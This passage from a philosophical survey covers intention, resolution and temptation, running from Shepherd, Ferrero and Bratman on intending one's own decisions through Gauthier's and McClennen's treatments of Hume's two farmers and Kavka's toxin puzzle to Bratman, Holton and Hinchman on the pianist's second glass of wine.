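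Although Pink counts decisions as free actions, he denies that people take particular decisions at will. Clara can raise her arm on Tuesday because she decided on Monday to raise it then, but she cannot decide on Tuesday to resign merely because she decided on Monday to take that decision. Pink thinks the special function of decisions is to ensure that the actions they lead to are rational. If so, Clara has reason to decide to resign only if that decision would lead her to do something sensible, and her decision on Monday doesn't make resigning any more sensible.

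Mele's account of deciding also makes it odd to intend a particular decision. Shepherd (2014) reports in *Deciding as Intentional Action* that many philosophers accept Mele's view that deciding to resign is forming the intention to resign, in a single momentary act. The act is intentional partly because it results from an earlier intention to decide *what to do*. So before Clara decides, she intends to choose among options such as resigning, staying and asking for a transfer. Shepherd observes that people rarely if ever intend to decide *to resign*, since they could simply intend to resign.

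This makes it hard to explain how people control their decisions. In the 1987 NBA Finals, Magic Johnson decided not to take an open shot, then took a hook shot from much closer four seconds later. He could guide the hook shot by a definite idea of how the movement should go, but he had no such idea of which decision to make when he decided against the first shot. Deliberation can also change what a person prefers. If Clara pictures her empty desk, she may feel new relief or dread. Galen Strawson concludes that most decisions are rational reflexes, not actions. Hugh McCann holds that in deciding, a person intends to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd replies that this makes her control over what she intends mysterious, since nothing earlier explains why she intends it. He proposes instead that people control their decisions through skill in deliberating and through where they direct their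 attention.

If Shepherd is right that deciding is an action, then even a philosopher who thinks people can intend only their own actions should accept that Clara can intend to decide. But she exercises the control he describes while she weighs her options. To exercise it on Monday, she would have to weigh them on Monday, and then she would be deciding already, instead of intending to decide later.

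### What an intention can settle

Many philosophers accept that restriction. Annette Baier wrote that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions", and others call this the *own action condition*. Deciding may be an action, but having an intention is a state of mind. If the condition is true, then strictly speaking, Clara cannot intend to have an intention on Tuesday. She can intend only to do something that will produce or preserve that intention.

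In *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, Ferrero (2013) rejects the condition. He starts with *aiming*, a simpler attitude in which an agent is set on bringing about some state of affairs. She has to start from her own situation and use her own powers, but she can aim at a distant effect of her conduct, the result of leaving something alone, or someone else's action. Intentions must also be stable and consistent with one another, but Ferrero argues that these further demands give no reason to restrict what an agent can intend. On his view, an intention need not be about the agent's own agency, even though she must use that agency to carry it out.

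Ferrero also distinguishes between getting what one aimed at and achieving it. Suppose Clara wavers all Tuesday morning, and then her manager insults her and she resolves on the spot to leave. She now has the intention she wanted, but she did not achieve it, because it came about independently of Monday's plan. An agent can, however, achieve a goal merely by watching events go well, ready to step in if they don't. In an uneventful week, Clara achieves her Tuesday intention this way, by leaving her Monday intention alone and watching for anything that might upset it.

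J. David Velleman holds that a person can intend only what her intention settles, whether the action is her own or someone else's. This raises a problem for joint activities, where each person's contribution depends on what the other decides. The same problem seems to arise between Clara on Monday and Clara on Tuesday. If she will be free on Tuesday to settle whether to resign, her Monday intention apparently cannot settle it. If her Monday intention does settle it, she apparently has nothing left to decide on Tuesday.

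Bratman replies that an intention can settle something that depends on another person's free choice, as long as one can predict the choice. For example, Clara can intend that the director have her letter by noon on Friday, even though the receptionist must choose to take it upstairs, because she knows that he will take it if she gives it to him. Similarly, she can intend on Monday to be resolved on Tuesday if she can predict that this intention will lead her to be resolved then. But if she would decide on Tuesday to leave no matter what she intended on Monday, her Monday intention would not settle anything, even though she could foresee her decision.

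Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, allows still more. In his example, he intends to have beers with his friends on Friday, even though he does not control whether they come. He argues that an intention is whatever state plays the role that Bratman and others describe, so anyone disposed to stick to a goal, rule out conflicting ones and take the means to it thereby intends it. Clara can be disposed in all these ways towards her Tuesday intention. She can refuse a second meeting with her manager, make a list on Monday night of her reasons for leaving, and telephone a former colleague who was glad to have left. Núñez would say that she intends to intend to resign.

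Núñez grants that English speakers might not use the word "intention" for all of these cases, and that some philosophers, such as Velleman, reserve it for states that include a belief in success. Velleman holds that a person who intends something reasons on the assumption that it will happen. Núñez disagrees. A man may intend to walk to work before the rain starts, be 99 per cent sure he will manage it, and still take an umbrella because getting wet would be terrible. Likewise, Clara can intend to be resolved on Tuesday without acting on Monday as if her resolve were certain. Núñez thinks an intention settles whether to pursue the goal, and she can settle that on Monday even if the result remains in doubt.

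This is a good argument that second-order intentions are possible, at least as intentions about an outcome. It does not resolve the worry about self-manipulation. If Clara hoped a friend would resign, she could use the same means on him by keeping him away from his manager and reminding him of his reasons.

### Predicting a decision and making it

Bratman's reply depends on Clara being able to predict her own decision. Some philosophers object that a person who is certain what she will do can no longer treat it as something to decide. Hieronymi (2026) disagrees in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society. She argues that we answer different questions when we predict whether we *will* do something and when we decide *whether to* do it. Clara can ask whether any of her colleagues will resign, but she can decide whether to resign only for herself.

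Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if she is certain that they will succeed, she still has to decide to go in order to walk intentionally, and her certainty doesn't prevent her from deciding. In a variation, a woman pays the scientists to make sure she decides at 7:30 every morning to go for a walk. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks that she may as well go.

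An outcome can therefore be certain and still depend on a person's decision. It can also be uncertain even though her decisions don't affect it, as with a genetic disorder that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever she does. This weakens the objection drawn from Velleman's condition, because Clara can be sure on Monday how she will decide on Tuesday and still have to make that decision.

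For the same reason, Clara cannot rely on Monday's intention alone to determine what she does on Tuesday. Sartre describes a gambler who, on Hieronymi's reading, treats his decision as if it would settle the future in advance, without his having to maintain it. Clara makes the same mistake if she thinks Monday's resolution will get her through lunch without any effort to hold to it.

Hieronymi also contrasts counting on one's later self with planning around her. A mother who thinks it best to let her child cry can, if all is well, count on herself to do so. If she knows that she will give in, she may leave the child with her partner and go out. She then treats her later decision as if someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi calls this a familiar kind of weakness of will and recommends planning around it. By that standard, Clara's self-manipulation may be respectable. If she believes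 that she should resign but expects to lose her nerve over lunch, cancelling the lunch is sensible. Cancelling it for the recruiter's sake, while believing that she should stay, would be less sensible.

### Keeping, protecting and deliberating

Holton thinks people regularly form intentions to protect other intentions. He defines a resolution as an intention that serves partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person fears she will have. He treats it as combining an intention to do something with a second-order intention not to let the first be deflected. Clara is only fickle if a new desire leads her to change her mind about a restaurant, but she is weak-willed if flattery over lunch makes her unreasonably abandon a resolution she formed to withstand it.

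To protect her resolution, Clara needs to intend something she can do. She would probably fail if she tried not to think about staying, because checking whether she was thinking about it would bring the thought back. Holton points out that it is almost impossible to obey a request not to think of the number two, but easy to obey a request not to do a long multiplication. The multiplication takes several steps, and a person can refrain from taking them. Changing one's mind about a job usually takes several steps too. At lunch, Clara may be unable to stop herself imagining a pay rise, but she can refrain from comparing staying with leaving again. She can also *rehearse* her resolution, Holton's term for reminding herself of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without suspending it.

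Shah's and Pink's arguments do not rule this out. Clara has already concluded that she should resign, so she can protect that conclusion without forming an intention for the wrong kind of reason. She also does not have to make a particular decision at will on Tuesday, because she succeeds if she makes no new decision about resigning. Merely intending to *keep* her intention requires even less, since on an uneventful Tuesday she can keep it by doing nothing.

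If Clara has not made up her mind by Monday, she can still intend to deliberate on Tuesday. She may plan to do it in the evening, after she has looked at her savings and heard her manager's offer. Shepherd notes that an intention to decide can also limit the options. For example, Clara might rule out carrying on as before and intend to choose on Tuesday between resigning and asking for a transfer. If she also ruled out the transfer, she would have nothing left to choose between and would have decided on Monday to resign.

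It is therefore doubtful that she can intend to reach a given verdict while leaving the question open. Suppose she intends to weigh the matter fairly on Tuesday and to conclude that she should resign. If she lets the intended conclusion control how she weighs the reasons, she isn't weighing them fairly. If she doesn't, she can hope for or predict that conclusion, but her intention plays no part in how she reaches it. As Núñez allows, she could still intend that by the end of Tuesday she will intend to resign, and choose whom to talk to with that in mind. But unless she bypasses her own judgement, as the neuroscientists might, her efforts will succeed only if she finds on Tuesday that the reasons for resigning are good enough.

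## Two farmers and a promise of help: whether a good plan justifies each of its steps

Other people who rely on someone's later intention must, too, expect her to find good enough reasons for it. David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they worked on both harvests together. But neither feels any kindness toward the other, and each knows it, so they work alone and lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

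Suppose Anna's corn is ripe this week and Ben's will be ripe next week. Each farmer gains 10 from being helped and loses 4 by helping.

| What happens | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ben helps this week, and Anna helps next week | 6 | 6 |
| Ben helps this week, and Anna stays at home next week | 10 | −4 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |

Once Ben has worked in Anna's field, she gets 6 if she helps him in return and 10 if she stays at home. If she considers only what she can gain from then on, she will stay at home. Ben can work this out in advance, so he doesn't help her, and they each get 0 instead of 6.

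Hume thinks that resolving to help would make no difference, because a resolution alone creates no obligation and no new motive. His remedy is the convention of promising. By using a certain form of words, Anna exposes herself to the penalty of never being trusted again if she doesn't help. This is causal binding, since it penalises one of her later options. She will help Ben if losing his trust would harm her by more than the 4 she saves by staying at home.

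In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) retells the story without the penalty. Anna is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where she will never meet her neighbours again. She is indifferent to Ben. She is also a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so she can get his help only by sincerely assuring him that she will return it. But if she judges each act by its own consequences, she knows that next week she will have sufficient reason to stay at home. She therefore expects to stay at home, so she can't sincerely assure Ben that she will help him. The toxin puzzle contains the same obstacle, but exchanges of help are much more common than offers of money for forming an intention.

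### Gauthier's test

Perhaps Anna should accept that 0 is the best a rational person in her position can get, even though better liars and people who care more about keeping their word will do better. Gauthier disagrees. He argues that rationality doesn't limit what Anna can do the way a bad back would. She is able to work in Ben's field, and would do so if she thought she had sufficient reason. If she follows her reasons perfectly and still does worse by her own standards than she might have done, he suspects that she has misunderstood her reasons.

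Gauthier also considers an opponent, possibly Derek Parfit, who says that Anna should convince herself that returning help is rational, even though it isn't, so that she can give the assurance and gain by it. Just as a false belief can be useful without being true, the opponent argues, an irrational way of deliberating might be useful without making the resulting acts rational. Gauthier rejects the parallel because he thinks single acts have no independent standard of success comparable to truth for beliefs. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

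He still has to say which commitments a rational person keeps. He calls an act *intentionally compatible* with an agent's earlier acts if she could have performed those earlier acts while intending to perform the later one. Someone can buy a plane ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with having bought the ticket. But Anna could not have sincerely assured Ben of her help while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is incompatible with her assurance.

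Gauthier first considers a rule that every act must be compatible with what the agent has already done. But suppose a man sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The friend would hardly mind if he didn't come, yet the rule would require him to go. Gauthier then considers requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational, but this is too lenient. A buyer might foolishly offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, take it, and then refuse to pay, arguing that his offer was irrationally high. An owner who knew he reasoned this way would not sell to him.

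Gauthier's solution is to compare two values at the time of action:

- *K*, how well the agent expects her life to go if she takes the best option compatible with her commitment.
- *N*, how well she expects it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.

If *K* is at least as great as *N*, she should keep the commitment. If *K* is smaller, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best from now on, which may still mean keeping it, for instance to protect her reputation. The man with the interview would have done better to promise nothing, so he may stay at home. If the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he has to pay, because he does no worse than if he had made no offer, even though a lower offer would have been better still.

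For Anna, *K* is 6 and *N* is 0, so she should help Ben. She could get 10 by staying at home, but the comparison excludes that option because it is incompatible with her assurance. Since she can foresee that she should help, she can give the assurance sincerely, and Ben can believe her.

For someone offered the toxin, *K* is a million dollars and a day's illness, and *N* is neither. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to drink. He adds that most people would agree to spend a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would get the same money without that night. But the straps would leave a person no choice in the morning, and the dispute is about what she should do when she has one. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that Gauthier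 has not ruled out "rational irrationality", in which it is rational to form an intention but irrational to carry it out.

### Threats that fail

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. In another of his farming stories, Anna and Ben share a lane to the public road, and Ben's farm is further along it. They have always maintained the shared stretch together. Ben now proposes to stop, because Anna will need to maintain it with or without him. Anna threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops.

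Suppose a usable lane is worth 10 to Anna, minus 3 if she and Ben share the upkeep or 6 if she does it alone. She gets 7 if Ben backs down, 4 if she maintains the lane by herself and 0 if nobody does. Now suppose Ben ignores her threat to leave the lane unrepaired. If Anna carries out the threat, she gets 0 (*K*). If she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone and got 4 (*N*). Since *K* is smaller than *N*, she should repair the lane. If she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

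The two cases differ because Anna has to return Ben's help only if her assurance has worked, but has to carry out her threat only if it has failed. In his earlier papers on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had argued that carrying out a failed threat could be rational if making it had been a good bet given what the agent knew at the time, but he withdrew this defence in 1994. When a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was not to her advantage, and he now thought she would be wrong to disregard this.

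The revision can prevent a worthwhile exchange. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help will be worth 8 to one farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while working alone is worth 5. If she gives an assurance and keeps it whatever happens, her expected value is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than she would get alone. But if she is unlucky, keeping it will leave her with 0, when she would have had 5 without it. Under the revised test she won't keep it in that case, so she can honestly offer help only on condition that her luck is good. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he works alone. Her conditional offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he declines, and she gets 5 from working alone instead of an expected 6.4.

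Gauthier accounts for some of these cases by letting the agent commit to a general policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut their prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose the firm money, yet still leave it better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Retaliation then passes the test, because *N* is now the value of having had no policy. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on whoever carried them out, since the harm would exceed everything gained from the policy. He also admits that no theory of reasons can guarantee that someone who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time.

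### Three ways through one decision tree

Edward McClennen reached a similar position by studying how a single person makes a series of choices. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) contrasts *myopic* choosers, who don't predict how they will choose later, with *sophisticated* choosers, who predict their later choices and adopt only plans they expect to carry out. He defends a third kind, the *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it.

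We can apply all three to Anna's harvest by adding one option. This week she can either rely on her own word or pay an agent 2 to make sure she helps Ben, under instructions she cannot revoke. If she relies on her word and Ben helps her, next week she chooses between helping him in return and staying at home. Assume Ben can predict what she will do and judge whether she is sincere.

| Chooser | What she does this week | What she would do next week | What she gets |
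|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gives her word and means it | Stay at home | 0, because Ben foresees this and doesn't help |
| Sophisticated | Pays the agent | Help Ben, because she has to | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 |
| Resolute | Gives her word and means it | Help Ben, because that was the plan | 10 − 4 = 6 |

If Ben could judge only Anna's sincerity, a myopic Anna would unintentionally fool him and get 10. In McClennen's own example, the myopic chooser harms only herself, because her preferences will change along the way. Ulysses would have chosen myopically if he had planned to sail past the Sirens without precautions, then abandoned the plan when he heard them sing. He made a sophisticated choice instead by having himself tied to the mast. A sophisticated chooser with no agent or rope to hold her to a plan can only settle for a less ambitious one, so Anna would have to harvest alone for 0.

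McClennen traces the sophisticated chooser's reasoning to two principles. One is that people should choose according to their preferences among outcomes. The other is *separability*, which requires a person to choose at each point in a plan exactly as she would if she were starting from there with no history. If Anna had a full barn and a neighbour who could use help, but had made no promise, she would stay at home. Separability therefore requires her to stay at home even after giving her word. McClennen keeps the first principle but rejects separability. He thinks people should assess the consequences of a whole plan together, not one step at a time. Enforcement can replace this kind of commitment, but only as a second-best solution, since it restricts people's privacy and freedom and uses up resources, such as the fee Anna pays the agent.

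It is less clear why Anna should go along with the plan next week, when she would do better to stay at home. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, by the philosopher Adrian Piper, explains McClennen's view that the later self has an incentive to comply when resolute choice gives the best result for the earlier and later selves together. Anna can see next week that a resolute person in her position ends up with 6 and a sophisticated one with 4. But by then she already has Ben's help, and it is hard to see how this comparison gives her an incentive to help him in return. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) acknowledges how much depends on whether people can carry out their resolutions. If they cannot, the resolute plan was never available, and the sophisticated chooser has lost nothing by passing it up.

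### What the agent still controls

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, objects that people can affect only what happens from the time they act. By next week Anna's corn is in the barn, and it will stay there whatever she does. She controls only whether she works in Ben's field, and working is worth 6 to her while not working is worth 10. Gauthier asks her to compare keeping her word with never having given it, but she can no longer choose the second. The same goes for someone who already has the billionaire's money and can still decline to drink the toxin. Bratman's modest kind of stability protects neither plan, because abandoning it would plainly be better.

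Parfit (2001) makes a similar point. A man tries to enslave his neighbour by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb, so the neighbour makes himself into someone who ignores threats. One day, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless the neighbour gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the neighbour to refuse, even though he knows they will both die. On the revised view, he should act on his disposition only if acquiring it has made his life go better. That may rule out refusing here, if he loses more by dying than he has gained from the disposition. But Parfit objects that a large enough past benefit would still make it rational to refuse and die. The neighbour could hand over the coconut, stay alive and lose none of that benefit.

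Gauthier has a partial answer. His main claim is about ways of deliberating, and a person who always deliberates as Bratman recommends will never get Ben's help under these conditions. Gauthier doesn't claim that Anna can secure last week's help by working this week, and he says that *N* need not correspond to anything she can still choose. She can use the comparison to judge whether the commitment has benefited her. In his objection, Bratman assumes that only the effects of an act from now on can count for or against it. That is close to separability, which Gauthier and McClennen both reject. They can agree that the past is fixed and still hold that how one came to face the present choice matters.

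A defender of resolute choice could also use Bratman's own account of reconsideration. Anna knew before she gave her word that she would gain by breaking it, decided to keep it anyway, and has learned nothing new since. It may therefore be rational for her to refuse to reopen a question she has already considered properly, and this refusal is not in itself rule worship. However, Bratman's reasons for leaving questions closed hardly apply here. Anna needs almost no effort to see that staying at home saves her 4, and since she is moving to Florida, nobody will have to coordinate with her again.

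I think these replies show that Bratman has not refuted Gauthier, but they don't show that Anna should go to Ben's field. They show that she would benefit from being someone who would go. Gauthier also needs the claim that an act is rational if the best way of deliberating selects it, which Levy and Parfit deny. The farmers example may also make his view look more attractive than it is, because Anna would be treating Ben badly if she stayed at home. Gauthier sets morality aside, but readers may find that hard. In the toxin case, nobody is wronged if the agent pours the toxin down the sink, and Gauthier concedes that his verdict there strikes some people as "utterly mad".

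### Plans that assume a fixed aim

Gauthier and McClennen both ask how well a plan serves the person who adopts it, so they need a standard for measuring this. Gauthier leaves the standard open. Anna's aim could be her own welfare, or that the world go as well as possible from her point of view. But *K* and *N* can only be compared if they are measured by the same aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) makes a similar assumption about the whole subject. It deals with agents whose choices serve their lasting concerns badly, and notes that someone too fragmented to have such concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices.

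Suppose that between the two harvests Anna has a religious conversion and stops caring about corn, though she still dislikes hard work. By her new values, Ben's help was worth nothing and returning it would be worth −4 to her. *K* is −4 and *N* is 0, so she may stay at home. By the values she had when she gave her word, *K* is still 6, so she should go. Gauthier mentions that a change of values can make it reasonable to change one's mind, but he leaves such cases for another occasion. His test also gives Anna no reason to resist the conversion.

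## The second glass of wine: keeping an intention when preferences shift for an hour

Anna's conversion would change her values permanently, but far more often a person's preferences change for an hour and then change back. Bratman gives the example of a pianist who eats dinner before she performs (retold in Metapsychology's review of *Faces of Intention*). One glass of wine does no harm, but a second would spoil her playing, so before dinner she resolves to stop at one. She is not an alcoholic, and she wants to play well. Yet when someone offers her the second glass, she would rather have it.

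Johanna Thoma describes a similar case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Someone plans to stream one episode of a television series during her coffee break, but after watching it she prefers to watch another. Thoma includes the option of watching nothing, and the equivalent option of drinking no wine is useful in the wine example too.

| Time | The pianist's ranking, best first |
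|---|---|
| Before dinner | One glass, no wine, two glasses |
| At dinner, after the first glass | Two glasses, one glass, no wine |
| After the performance | One glass, no wine, two glasses |

In Bratman's case, the pianist's judgement changes at dinner, and for the moment she values a second glass of wine more than a good performance. If she felt a craving but still judged it better to stop, her own judgement would favour refusing. She made her resolution because she expected this change in preference, so it would be odd if the new preference alone were enough to cancel it. The crudest economic model leaves nothing to discuss here, because it assumes that whatever she chooses reveals what she preferred at the time.

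### Two principles that make refusal puzzling

Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, sets out the two principles from which Bratman builds the problem:

- *The linking principle:* a person should not form an intention that she believes she ought rationally to revise when the time comes to act.
- *The standard view:* what it is rational for her to do at a given time depends on how she ranks her options at that time.

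Bratman's full statement of the linking principle applies to someone who deliberates now and decides to do something later, in circumstances she specifies. If she expects to have rational control over what she does in those circumstances, she must not also think that she should then abandon the intention for an alternative. The condition about control exempts Ulysses, because the ropes take the choice away from him.

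The pianist cannot physically prevent herself from drinking a second glass of wine. She knows before dinner that she will come to prefer two glasses to one. The standard view implies that she ought to drink the second glass once her preference shifts, and the linking principle then implies that she should not resolve before dinner to refuse it.

A sophisticated chooser accepts both principles. Unless she has some other way of stopping herself, she expects one glass to lead to two. She now ranks two glasses last, so she orders water. She ends up with no wine, even though she prefers one glass to none before dinner, at dinner and after the performance. If she could have relied on a resolution to stop at one, she could have had the first glass without going on to the second.

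Strong resolution, the counterpart here of McClennen's resolute choice, keeps the linking principle and drops the standard view. The pianist's ranking of her options when she made the resolution determines what she should do at dinner, so she drinks one glass and plays well. Holton objects that this makes too little of her agency at the moment of action and treats her like a machine locked into a plan. Strong resolution also wrongly implies that Clara ought to drink the toxin the next afternoon, because before midnight she would rank getting a million dollars and a day's illness above getting neither. Bratman wants an account on which the pianist can rationally refuse the second glass and Clara can't rationally drink the toxin.

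### Regret at the end of the plan

He looks for the difference in how each of them will feel once it is all over. His *no-regret condition* has two clauses:

- If the agent sticks to her intention, then at the plan's end she will be glad that she did.
- If she abandons it, then at the plan's end she will regret having done so.

The pianist satisfies both. After the performance, she will be glad if she stopped at one glass and regret it if she didn't. Clara satisfies neither, because she would regret making herself ill for nothing and would not regret leaving the vial alone. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman, 2016) brings out the contrast by having the billionaire pay Clara for drinking the toxin. Faced with the noxious liquid, she might waver, but she could steady herself by thinking that she would not be sorry afterwards. When he pays only for the intention, she can't steady herself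 this way, because she would be sorry.

It is less obvious why a regret that the pianist does not yet feel should matter to her at dinner. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) offers two arguments, both about someone who adopts a general policy of one glass at dinner. One starts from the usefulness of stable plans, which supports a presumption in favour of an existing policy, even for a person who has reopened the question. The presumption only places the burden of proof on the case for drinking. It doesn't add a reason to refuse the wine, which would be bootstrapping. Ordinarily, her preference for the second glass would meet that burden, because people base their policies on such preferences to begin with, and clinging to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". But a planning agent normally identifies with how she will later see things. If she knows that she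 will regret acting on tonight's preference, Bratman argues, the preference can no longer override the policy.

His other argument is about which of her attitudes determine where she stands. In his account, to value something is roughly to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deliberating. Such policies connect a person's thinking and conduct over the years, which gives them a claim to determine where she stands. Her one-glass policy has a stronger claim than her preference for a second glass just this once, because it governs many evenings rather than a single piece of reasoning.

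This second argument applies only if the policy is general. A pianist who performs once a year and makes a resolution just for that night has one isolated commitment set against another. The argument from regret still applies to her, provided she identifies with the person she will be when she walks off the stage.

Even so, regret may be a poor test. Holton describes Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, but he keeps ending up back with the other, until none of the three trusts the others. All three can see that he ought to commit to one woman and stay with her. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he will not regret abandoning a commitment, so the second clause fails. If he is discontented by nature, he will regret keeping it, so the first clause fails. In either case, he could rationally persist without meeting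 the condition. Holton concludes that regret is a sign that something substantive went wrong in a choice, and that avoiding regret is not a formal requirement on choosing.

### Trusting the self who decided

Yuri's case suggests that the condition excludes some sensible resolutions. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) argues that it also admits an impossible one. Suppose Clara has an important lecture to give on the afternoon when she is due to drink the toxin. She has just thought of a serious objection to her argument, and she needs all her concentration to answer it. Reconsidering whether to drink would distract her, and the distraction would do her more harm than the illness, which won't begin until late that night. She therefore expects that she won't reconsider, and that she will be right not to.

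Both clauses now hold. Clara won't regret drinking, because following through without further thought left her free to prepare. If she fails to drink because she reopened the question, she will regret reopening it. By Bratman's test, she should be able to form the intention at midnight. Hinchman thinks she still can't. In his view, the new story is two toxin puzzles, one rewarding her for forming the intention and the other for leaving it unexamined. A second billionaire could replace the lecture by offering another million for keeping the intention until noon without deliberating again. Neither reward is for drinking. Clara can expect that it will be reasonable not to reconsider, but not that it will be reasonable to drink the toxin, which is what she has to intend.

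Readers may be less sure of this than of Kavka's original verdict, and Hinchman himself took the opposite view in an earlier paper. In the original puzzle Clara foresees that she will drop the intention by the afternoon, but here she foresees that she will keep it. She would still be carrying out a plan whose content she never had reason to adopt.

On Hinchman's alternative account, someone who acts on an earlier intention without deliberating again is trusting the self who formed it. To trust, in his sense, is to rely on someone while remaining ready to stop at any evidence that they don't deserve it. When a person forms an intention, she invites her later self to trust her in this way. The important question at the plan's end is then whether she will feel *trust-regret*, his term for regret at having trusted herself. She may regret an act that had harmful effects nobody could foresee without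 regretting the trust, or regret only the trust if a foolish plan happened to turn out well.

Over the wine, the pianist may think the self who made the resolution was a poor guide. But she thinks so only because of a passing preference, and by midnight her earlier self will seem sensible again. If Clara thought about it at noon, she would also judge her earlier self a poor guide, but no passing preference would be causing that judgment, so it would last.

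This explains the two cases better than plain regret does, but it depends heavily on what it means to deserve trust. Clara's midnight self doesn't deserve trust because there is no good reason to drink, while the pianist's earlier self does because playing well is worth giving up a glass of wine. Trust lets the afternoon's reasons still count in the evening, but only if there were good reasons in the afternoon.

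### Leaving the question closed

Holton also gives the resolution a role at dinner, but he locates it in whether the pianist thinks again at all. Holton divides the linking principle into two:

- *Weak Link:* a person should not form an intention if she believes that, at the time of action, she ought to reconsider and revise it.
- *Strong Link:* she should not form an intention if she believes that she ought to revise it *if* she reconsiders.

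Anyone who thinks people should reconsider whenever doing so would change their minds will treat the two as equivalent. Holton rejects Strong Link with a naval example. A captain's instruments show an attacker within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. By waiting and calculating, he could find its exact position and sink it with a single missile. But he expects other attacks that will need his attention, so he decides now to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If he reconsidered then, he would do the calculation and fire one missile. His plan is still sensible, because using more missiles saves him time.

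Reconsidering would be a disadvantage for the captain, as it would for Clara before her lecture. But he has a reason to fire the barrage, because it will stop the attacker, and he will not later wonder how he could have trusted such a plan. This somewhat supports Hinchman's view that the disadvantage of reconsidering cannot by itself make an intention possible.

The pianist can satisfy Weak Link while violating Strong Link. If she reconsidered at dinner, she would choose the second glass, but she need not think that she ought to reconsider. Holton holds that it would be irrational for her to reopen the question, conclude that drinking is rational, and then refuse. It is not irrational for her to leave the question closed, even if reopening it would have changed her mind.

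*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defends this against the charge of bootstrapping. A young smoker has good reason to give up soon but no special reason to choose one day over another. If she has resolved to stop next week, it is reasonable for her to enjoy this morning's cigarette, and if she has resolved to stop today, it is reasonable to forgo it. Her resolution therefore seems to create a reason out of nothing. Holton replies that it gives her a reason not to *reconsider* when she is prompted by the desire it was meant to defeat. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but perfectly rational. Refusing to reopen a resolution is like avoiding long division.

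For this to work, the refusal to reconsider has to come from habit. Someone who stops to decide whether this is a good occasion for reconsidering has already begun to reconsider. Holton therefore doubts that anybody could use the method to win Kavka's million, because the offer is a one-off and nobody has grown up with a habit suited to it. He thinks that if people received the necessities of life only for intending some later, pointless suffering, parents would bring up their children not to reopen such intentions, much as they teach them not to reopen a question once they have made a promise. In that world, he thinks, the habit would seem rational.

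Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, replies that making toxin cases common changes nothing. Each time, Clara can still see that she already has the money and could have kept it without getting sick. She may be content with the overall result and still feel like an idiot for drinking. As with Gauthier's way of deliberating, the habit can be useful even if the particular act isn't.

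The pianist can also give in to temptation without reconsidering her decision. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers emails, goes for coffee, stares at his bookshelf and reformats his bibliography, believing that he is getting on with the paper. By noon he has added one paragraph and a footnote. He has violated his decision without ever taking it back, and because he wanted to avoid writing, he counts as having given in to temptation. Similarly, a person who has given up drinking on weekdays may tell herself that a small glass isn't really drinking. Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton overlook such cases because they concentrate on decisions that specify exactly what keeping them requires. The pianist's resolution not to have a second glass is unusually exact. If she had resolved only to drink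 moderately, refusing to reconsider would not have protected her, and she would have needed good judgement about what counted as moderate.

Holton's resolution, which Liberman (2016) describes in *Reconsidering Resolutions* as a pair of first- and second-order intentions, therefore blocks only one route to the second glass. Bratman's argument from regret has a wider scope, because it applies even to a pianist who has reconsidered at the table and still ranks the wine first.

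### Philosophers who think that intentions bind less

In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. As he approaches the gaming table, he remembers his resolution and finds that it does nothing to hold him back. To refrain, he has to resolve all over again. The pianist could have the same experience as she looks at the bottle. Sartre is writing about freedom, and being free to break a resolution doesn't show that the gambler can break it rationally. But several recent philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about rationality.

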